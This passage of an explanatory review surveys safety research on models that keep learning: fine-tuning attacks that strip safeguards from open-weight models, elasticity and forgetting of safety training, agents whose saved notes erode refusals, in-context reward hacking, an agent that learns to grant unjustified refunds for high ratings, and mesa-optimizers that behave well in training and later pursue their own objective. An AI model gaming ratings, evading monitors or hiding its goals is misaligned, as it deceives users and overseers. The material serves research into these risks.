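Even here, the weights stay fixed while each version is in use. A correction from one programmer joins a large batch of data that slightly changes the next version for everybody. Such frequent updates are also unusual. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that most other providers release new models only every few months, and Downes, writing in late November 2026, still describes language models as normally frozen after training. Products that keep memory files still rely on saved text to remember individual users.

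### Where learning is stored and how long it lasts

The usual contrast between prompts and weights combines where information is held, in text or in weights, with how long it affects the model. These methods separate the two.

| | Ends with the answer or session | Lasts until someone removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | An ordinary prompt | Saved notes copied into later prompts |
| Weights | Test-time training | Context distillation, self-edits |

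By the definitions used so far, test-time training is neither in-context learning, because it changes weights, nor in-weights learning, because the change doesn't persist across prompts. A developer can keep a generated adapter for months or make a new one for every question, as in *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). Saved notes can influence a model for longer than its weights do if the developer replaces those weights every few hours.

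Hypernetworks make the distinction between text and weights less clear. *vSFT* (2026) points out that people can store and edit an adapter as text, and turn it into weights only when they need it. They can read the text but not the adapter made from it, and deleting the text removes its effect only if nobody has kept the adapter. Similarly, lessons that a developer has distilled from saved notes stay in the model after the notes are deleted.

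## Limiting what a released model can learn

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can use the same training methods as its developer. The developer can't recall the copies or monitor their use, and a filter that runs outside the network is easy to delete. Developers of open-weight models have therefore tried to build limits into the weights, either by leaving out dangerous knowledge or by making the model hard to retrain.

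### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Training a model to refuse dangerous questions leaves the answers in its weights, and a little further training can undo the refusals. To keep the knowledge out from the start, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of documents, and the strictest filter removed the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

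The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless facts. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

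The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't change their scores, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects. That text couldn't have taught the model the biology it seemed to lack, so circuit breaking had probably hidden the knowledge without removing it.

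Ten thousand updates may not stop a determined attacker. The EA Forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the computing for them would cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable training text to be a bigger obstacle. The collection that supplied their text and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble. The researchers don't know how much of that material an attacker would need.

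Safeguards also become cheaper to break as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of breaking one falls by a factor of r each year, a safeguard that must still cost an attacker B to break after t years has to cost B × rᵗ to break today. The essay uses 1.4 for r if only hardware improves and 4.2 if algorithms improve too. Keeping the cost above $10,000 for three years would then require a safeguard that costs about $27,000 to break now in the first case, or $740,000 in the second. No safeguard can add more protection than the cost of training a similar model from scratch, which is also falling. The essay reports finding no published measurements of how resistance changes with model size, so the $200 figure may not apply to larger models.

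Filtering seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data, the resulting models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive or agree to a harmful request without such knowledge. They also tried adding documents with deliberately wrong biology, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

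### A prompt can supply what the weights lack

Filtering training data limits what a model knows from its weights, but the model can still learn from its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 questions, each of which a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary of a particular research paper. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models worse at using these summaries, so it complements filtering. But no combination of filtering and circuit breaking withstood fine-tuning together with a summary in the prompt.

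Unlearning means removing knowledge from a trained model, ideally so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on the data. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argued in *UnUnlearning* that this weakness is unavoidable, because even an ideally unlearned model can use the knowledge once someone supplies it in a prompt.

In their example, a model has learned that a tiger is a big, striped cat and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer then removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still knows what "big", "striped" and "cat" mean, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and ask questions about it. Removing those simpler ideas as well would damage what the model knows about zebras. If M is the original model and M′ the model after unlearning, some prompt c gives

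M′(c + x) ≈ M(x)

for a question x about tigers.

The argument assumes that the user has the missing information or can find it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model probably adds little when a person could find the same material with a search engine. The model might still help by explaining the material or combining it with other knowledge. The tiger example also shows that the missing piece can be small and harmless in itself.

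Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. A company can do this for a model that runs on its own servers, but not for downloaded weights. On a company's servers, a model's ability to use supplied knowledge can also be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive material in a database that the model can consult only when working for trusted users. The argument in *UnUnlearning* doesn't cover unlearning for privacy, which aims to honour a person's request to withdraw their data.

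### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

MAML looks for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, reversed this aim for harmful tasks. Their inner loop plays the attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps. The outer loop then adjusts the original weights so that the copy does badly at every step, while the model remains good at a task the developer wants to keep:

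θ ← θ − η ∇[ L_wanted(θ) − (1/K) Σₖ L_harmful(θₖ) ]

Here θₖ denotes the copy's weights after k steps. The update raises the harmful loss because that loss has a minus sign in front of it.

The experiments used a very small language model and a set of professional biographies with gender-neutral pronouns. The wanted task was to identify each person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. After fine-tuning on the blocked task, the protected model did about as well on it as a network that started from random weights, and it could still identify professions. Simulating 16 steps of an attack was enough to protect against attackers who took up to 1,000 steps. Without this inner loop of simulated steps, the method didn't prevent the model from learning the blocked task.

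Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama 3 8B. Their method, TAR, first suppresses the unwanted knowledge by ordinary means and then looks for weights that minimise

λ_TR E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain L_retain(θ)

The first term averages the loss L_TR over simulated attacks, where attack(θ) is the model's weights after an attack. L_TR is low if the safeguard has survived. The second term preserves ordinary abilities by penalising poor predictions on harmless text and changes in the model's activations on that text. The two λ values set the balance between the terms. Like Reptile, TAR reduces computation by not differentiating through the inner loop.

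The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the researchers maximised the attacker's loss, as Henderson and colleagues had done, the loss exploded during the first few steps of the simulated attack but stayed low in later ones. Rewarding high entropy, which means spreading probability over many possible tokens, worked better and eventually held back the simulated attacker at every step.

On a biosecurity test, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after each of 26 fine-tuning attacks, while models protected by earlier methods recovered to 61–66%. But TAR lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and it was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated ones.

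### How well the resistance lasts

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) repeated three of those attacks on the TAR model, running each five times with different random seeds. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed and the third partly succeeded. Those results were within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60%. An attacker needs only one successful run, so average results can make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

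Some fine-tuning runs on the TAR model failed. The gradient was extremely large at the start of fine-tuning, so the first updates probably overshot and damaged the model. A defence could instead slow an attacker by making the gradient small, so that each step achieves little. Whether a large initial gradient stops an attack depends on how the attacker trains, and a failed run doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

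In an earlier version of the TAR model, the knowledge was still accessible without any fine-tuning. That version scored near chance on questions in the test's standard format, but above 45% on the same questions in the model's usual chat format. A corrected version fixed this problem but often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers claim protection only against the attacks they have tested, much as a safe may be rated only to withstand common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

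By 2026, no method of this kind had proved dependable against a determined attacker. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested whether 21 open-weight models would still refuse harmful requests after nine kinds of tampering. The researchers tuned each attack to each model and counted only results that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a general test. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. A released TAR model's worst result was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but even before tampering it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45. When the researchers applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly with one and had no effect on the other two.

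Some defences did better against a weaker attack with few updates and little harmful data. Once tuned, a method called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might therefore help against accidental damage, which matters because fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful. Hossain and colleagues didn't test data filtering, so their results don't contradict those in *Deep Ignorance*.

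### Drifting back towards pretrained behaviour

Some resistance to fine-tuning arises without anyone designing it, and it works against safety training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour when trained further, which they call elasticity. Models trained on more examples of good behaviour deteriorated faster when later trained on examples of the opposite. Their performance dropped quickly until it neared the pretrained level, then much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those pretrained on more data.

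Their explanation treats a model as a program that compresses its training data. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

|D_pretraining| × Δ_pretraining ≈ |D_safety| × Δ_safety

Here |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is how much worse the model fits it. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the disturbance worsens the fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less. The proof assumes that the model fits all the datasets together, but real models train on them in sequence. The formula therefore can't be used to predict the damage from a particular round of fine-tuning.

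*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that most of the drift comes from examples with large gradients, whose answers differ greatly from what the safety-trained model would predict. Someone fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose might therefore preserve more of its safety training by choosing examples carefully.

Fine-tuning can leave a trace even after a model returns to its earlier behaviour. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on positive film reviews and then reversed the training until their behaviour scores matched the original model's. In one run, the original model gave the positive reviews an average log-probability of −3.000 per token. After the reversal, the figure was −2.893 where the positive training had lasted 128 steps and −2.874 where it had lasted 1,024. Models that had trained longer on positive reviews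 also relearned the behaviour faster. A pull towards pretraining can't by itself explain these differences, because all the models had the same pretraining. The same effect could make unwanted behaviour easier to bring back after a developer has apparently trained it away.

### Safety training fades sooner than other skills

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a safety task and a capability task, one after the other, in either order. The safety tasks included recognising toxic statements and answering questions without relying on stereotypes, while the capability tasks tested science and common sense. Every task had the same number of training examples.

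In all nine pairings, the model forgot more of the safety task after training on the capability task than it forgot of the capability task after training on the safety task. The average losses were about 18 and 4 percentage points, respectively. In the most lopsided case, accuracy on the stereotype questions fell by 43 points after training on science questions, while accuracy on the science questions fell by 1 point in the reverse order. A third safety task, responding politely to criticism of an unsafe remark, lost less than 5 points in every pairing. Unlike the other tasks, it required free-form answers, which may have protected it.

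Ung and colleagues suggest that the shape of the loss around the trained weights explains the difference. If the second task moves the weights by Δθ, the loss on the first rises by about

½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ ρ ‖Δθ‖²

where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction and ρ is its largest curvature. The same movement can do more damage where the curve is steep. Two of the three safety tasks ended in much sharper curves than the capability tasks, and the third, which the model forgot least, did not. With only six tasks, this is limited evidence. Pretraining may also have helped to preserve the science and common-sense skills, which would fit the account of elasticity.

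The forgetting was uneven within the safety tasks too. After each of the three capability tasks, the model's ability to recognise toxic statements fell most for statements about Muslims, in one case by 10 points more than the average. An overall safety score would not show this. Retraining on a small part of the forgotten data helped models recover, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make the people who fine-tune it include this step.

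## Overseeing a model that keeps learning after it is tested

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, but a model in use can also change without anyone deciding to retrain it. It reads long conversations, looks up notes from earlier ones and, in a few products, gets new weights every few hours. How well a pre-release test predicts later behaviour depends on what the model has learned since, and whether that learning is in its context, its notes or its weights.

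### Four places where learning can accumulate

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, write the probability of an answer y to an input x as p(y | z, x), where z is everything the system carries over from earlier use, including the conversation so far, saved notes and changes to its weights. A test result stays valid if z never changes, but once it does, the system can answer the same question differently for different users or from one month to the next.

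| | Who can read it | How to reset it | Who it affects | What a test before release covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | Developer, monitors and, in part, the user | Start a new conversation | One conversation | A sample of possible prompts |
| Stored notes | Anyone with access, if they are in plain text | Delete the notes and any copies | One user, or everyone who shares them | The model with no notes or invented ones |
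| Temporary weight changes | Nobody directly | Happens when the document or session ends | One document or session | The starting weights, and updates on sample texts |
| Lasting weight changes | Nobody directly | Restore an earlier copy, losing what came later | Everyone who uses the updated model | Only the version tested |

What a model learns can also move between these places. An agent can reach a conclusion in one conversation, save it as a note and read it in hundreds of later ones, and its developer may then train the next version on those conversations. Starting a new conversation clears the prompt, but the conclusion can remain in the note and in any weights trained on those conversations.

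Lasting weight changes are the hardest to cover with tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is that it loses its certification, because every benchmark report, safety review and outside approval refers to one exact set of weights. A company that updates a single shared model in batches can rerun its tests before each release, as Cursor does. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that such retesting isn't feasible if updates are frequent and each user's copy learns separately.

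### Why text is easier to oversee than weights

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (Terry et al., 2026) argues that the risks are much greater when people can't read what a model has learned and nothing limits how far it can move from the version they tested. If an agent keeps what it learns in text, a monitor can search its notes for changed goals, and a developer can delete them. A filter can check what the agent retained as well as what it was shown. If someone teaches the agent a forbidden subject in many small, innocent-looking pieces, the filter could examine those pieces together in the notes.

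One disadvantage of keeping everything an agent has learned in ordinary text files is that the agent can pass it on by copying them, without access to any weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists recent studies in which errors and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another.

A more basic objection is that people can read a note without knowing what the model will infer from it. About ten harmless biographical facts were enough to make Llama answer as Hitler, and someone who read those facts one at a time might have approved them all. Notes can also mislead by what they leave out. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that when an agent keeps the notes that help it complete tasks, it gradually loses the ones about safety, and nothing in the remaining notes shows that a rule ever existed. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how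 notes become less accurate when an agent repeatedly summarises its own summaries.

The objection weakens the case for text but doesn't overturn it. A tester can give a copy of the model the same notes, remove them one at a time and see which one changes its behaviour, whereas nobody can remove a single lesson from the weights so cleanly. But the tester has to run the model to find this out, because reading the notes isn't enough.

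### Reward hacking within one prompt

A model's behaviour can drift even within one conversation. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model edit each of 23 college application essays over five rounds, while another copy scored the essays and suggested improvements. Both copies had the same written criteria, covering grammar, depth, detail and style. Three human readers later scored each essay by those criteria, and no reader saw two versions of the same essay.

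With GPT-3.5, the judge scored the edited essays much higher than the human readers did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both scores kept rising only on grammar. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores were rising again by the end.

The researchers suspect that the writer and judge shared the same blind spots because they were the same model. But they also gave each essay to a fresh copy of the judge that hadn't seen the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. This result counts against their explanation, because the fresh copy must have had the same blind spots. The essays alone therefore didn't cause the inflated scores.

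The history of the conversation seems to have mattered more. The gap was clear when the writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when they shared three rounds than when they shared one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, though 23 essays may have been too few to detect a real one. A developer who uses a model to check another model's work can easily reduce the risk by giving the final version to a judge that hasn't seen the earlier rounds.

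### Agents that learn from their own notes

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety of agents before and after they learned from their own work. One agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Adding these notes to its prompt lowered its refusal rate for harmful code requests from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as references and to decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

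An agent can also learn from its notes to chase good ratings. One study used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one medical case the user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered only reassurance and deep breathing. Seven leading models of the time acted against the interests of users or others in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no record. Since the researchers wrote the records themselves, the figure doesn't show how often agents would write such misleading notes.

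In a simulation of customer service, an agent did write its own. The researchers ran it for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, so a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. At round 60 it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

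Notes from entirely harmless tasks can have a similar effect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents build on seven models collect notes from ordinary web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. With a fixed set of notes, all seven models carried out more harmful tasks on all three tests. To check whether longer prompts were to blame, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. These are the shares of harmful web tasks that agents carried out when they added notes as they worked:

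| Model | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes therefore caused most of the change. The researchers read the cases where notes had made a safe response unsafe, and found that the notes mostly described how to get things done. The notes gave the agents many examples of acting and none of declining. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless.

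Part of the change came from greater competence. In some cases the notes only helped the agent format its output correctly, so it completed a harmful task it had previously failed by accident. Depending on the model, this was the main cause in up to 17% of the web cases and 39% of the household ones. When Weixiang Zhao and colleagues added notes about refusing harmful requests, agents carried out fewer of them but also refused more harmless ones.

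### Models that train themselves

Shao and colleagues also tested models that had changed their own weights. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Every model they tested was less safe afterwards, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In the two models they tracked over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually, whereas the customer service agent had changed suddenly. Some of the tested models had started without a developer's usual safety training, so they had less safety to lose than a released assistant would.

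Other models in the study did behave more safely at first. An agent trained to operate a computer initially refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but it did neither after training on tasks chosen to address its failures.

The damage was hard to repair. Further safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

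### Testing a system over time

Since one test can't detect later drift, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running a learning system through long periods of simulated use before release. Testers would pause its learning at intervals, measure its behaviour and use the records to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy's behaviour will change.

They also explain why this could fail. Small differences in experience may grow until forecasts are useless, as in weather prediction. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and simulated use might lead it to only some of them. Simulated use can therefore prove that a bad pattern exists but can't rule one out, however many runs go well. They recommend designs that limit how much a system can learn between checks and pause or reverse its learning when forecasts become unreliable.

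Terry and colleagues suggest a related safeguard, in which a model learns from an output only after a monitor has approved it. The developer would need to keep the monitor's scores away from the model, which could otherwise learn to get past the monitor.

### What a learned learner pursues

When a trained network runs its own learning procedure, nobody directly chooses what that procedure aims at. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent fits this definition, and if the network it produces does too, they call the network a mesa-optimizer. They call the developer's training objective the base objective and the one inside the network the mesa-objective.

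Training favours networks that score well on the training tasks, and several mesa-objectives may score equally well on them. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It could be looking for doors or for red things and get the same training score either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that looks for red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place. The ship dispatchers' ambiguous examples created a similar problem, though nobody has shown that those models search internally for anything.

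Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a network that understands it is being trained and has an objective that extends beyond training. Such a network could behave well to keep training from changing its objective, then pursue that objective once it detects that training is over. One sign it might notice is a larger store of memories, so a system that accumulates notes after release could accidentally reveal that training has ended. Hubinger and colleagues call their argument speculative. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) has since provided evidence that a model can influence the outcome of its training.

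The regression experiments support one part of the argument, that training can produce a network that runs an optimization nobody programmed. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the idea to next-token prediction. It proposes that a transformer builds a small model of each sequence and improves that model by gradient steps as it processes the sequence. The paper studies the case where the small model is linear.

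These experiments don't show that the inner objective differs from the one the developers chose. The networks reduced squared error, which is also what their training rewarded, and they had no actions to plan. When von Oswald and colleagues' networks failed, they did so because their step size was wrong, whereas the agent in the maze keeps its skill but uses it for the wrong purpose.

Hubinger and colleagues considered the bandit experiments the closest existing work to mesa-optimization. The networks chose actions, but the experiments weren't designed to tell whether a network was pursuing reward or something that usually accompanies it.

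### Incentives that an outer loop can reveal

A system can start to pursue something its developers didn't intend even if the learner inside it never searches or plans. A news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, or by changing its readers so that their clicks are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the second route, in which a learner changes its own future data. They call an incentive hidden if the learner doesn't act on it. For example, a learner that optimizes only its immediate reward has no reason to influence tomorrow's data.

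They tested this with a simple game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Each round it either cooperates or defects, and its reward is

(1 if it cooperated last round) − (½ if it cooperates now) − ½

Defecting always gains the learner half a point now and loses it a full point in the next round. The researchers wanted the learner to consider only the current round, so it should always defect. If it cooperated, it would be giving up reward now to improve its future situation. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always defected.

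The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains several copies at once, regularly replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the reward and the inner learning rule had not changed.

The arithmetic shows why. Suppose a copy cooperates with a steady probability p. It also cooperated in the previous round with probability p, so its average reward is

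p − p/2 − ½ = (p − 1)/2

This rises with p, so the outer loop tends to keep the copies that cooperate more. The inner loop treats the previous move as fixed and responds only to the penalty, −p/2. The population can move towards cooperation without any copy planning ahead.

Cooperation also arose without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even when set to ignore future rewards. It tended to repeat its moves, so cooperation often followed cooperation and looked more rewarding than it was.

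To remedy this, the researchers rotated the learners through separate copies of the game, so that each learner's cooperation benefited the next one to arrive. This brought cooperation back down close to its original level, except in small populations with very frequent replacement, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy failed in a simulation of news recommendation. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers came back more often the more they liked the top story. Adding the outer loop made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and altered the mix of readers faster. These larger changes occurred only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that, the outer loop led to smaller changes than ordinary training.

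The learners were very small, and the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would influence readers, but the selection effect doesn't depend on the size of the learner. A company that keeps whichever version of an assistant gets the best ratings could favour versions that change what users want, even if no individual training run rewards this. Inspecting the training objective would not reveal the problem, because the incentive comes from how the company chooses between versions.

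### Open questions from 2024

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) lists eight open questions about in-context learning. It argues that unless developers understand how in-context learning works, they can't predict how it might change a deployed model, for instance by giving the model a dangerous ability or bypassing a safeguard.

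Researchers have since made the most progress on which properties of training data produce in-context learning and how it differs from fine-tuning. The findings about training data come mostly from small networks, and nobody has confirmed them in full-scale pretraining.

Research on mesa-optimization has made less progress. Anwar and colleagues considered the evidence for it overwhelming in simple supervised tasks but thought it unclear whether language modelling produces it, and later tests haven't settled that question.

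Another unresolved question is whether a model can be prompted into any behaviour at all. Anwar and colleagues cite a proof that a fairly small transformer can approximate any continuous function given the right prompt. If ordinary training produced such models, no amount of safety training could rule out a harmful prompt. But the proof uses specially constructed weights and unrealistically long prompts. No prompt could fully adapt the coin-tossing networks to a mixture of two coins, which suggests that prompting has limits, but those networks were very small. Neither result shows how far a prompt can change the behaviour of a full-sized language model.
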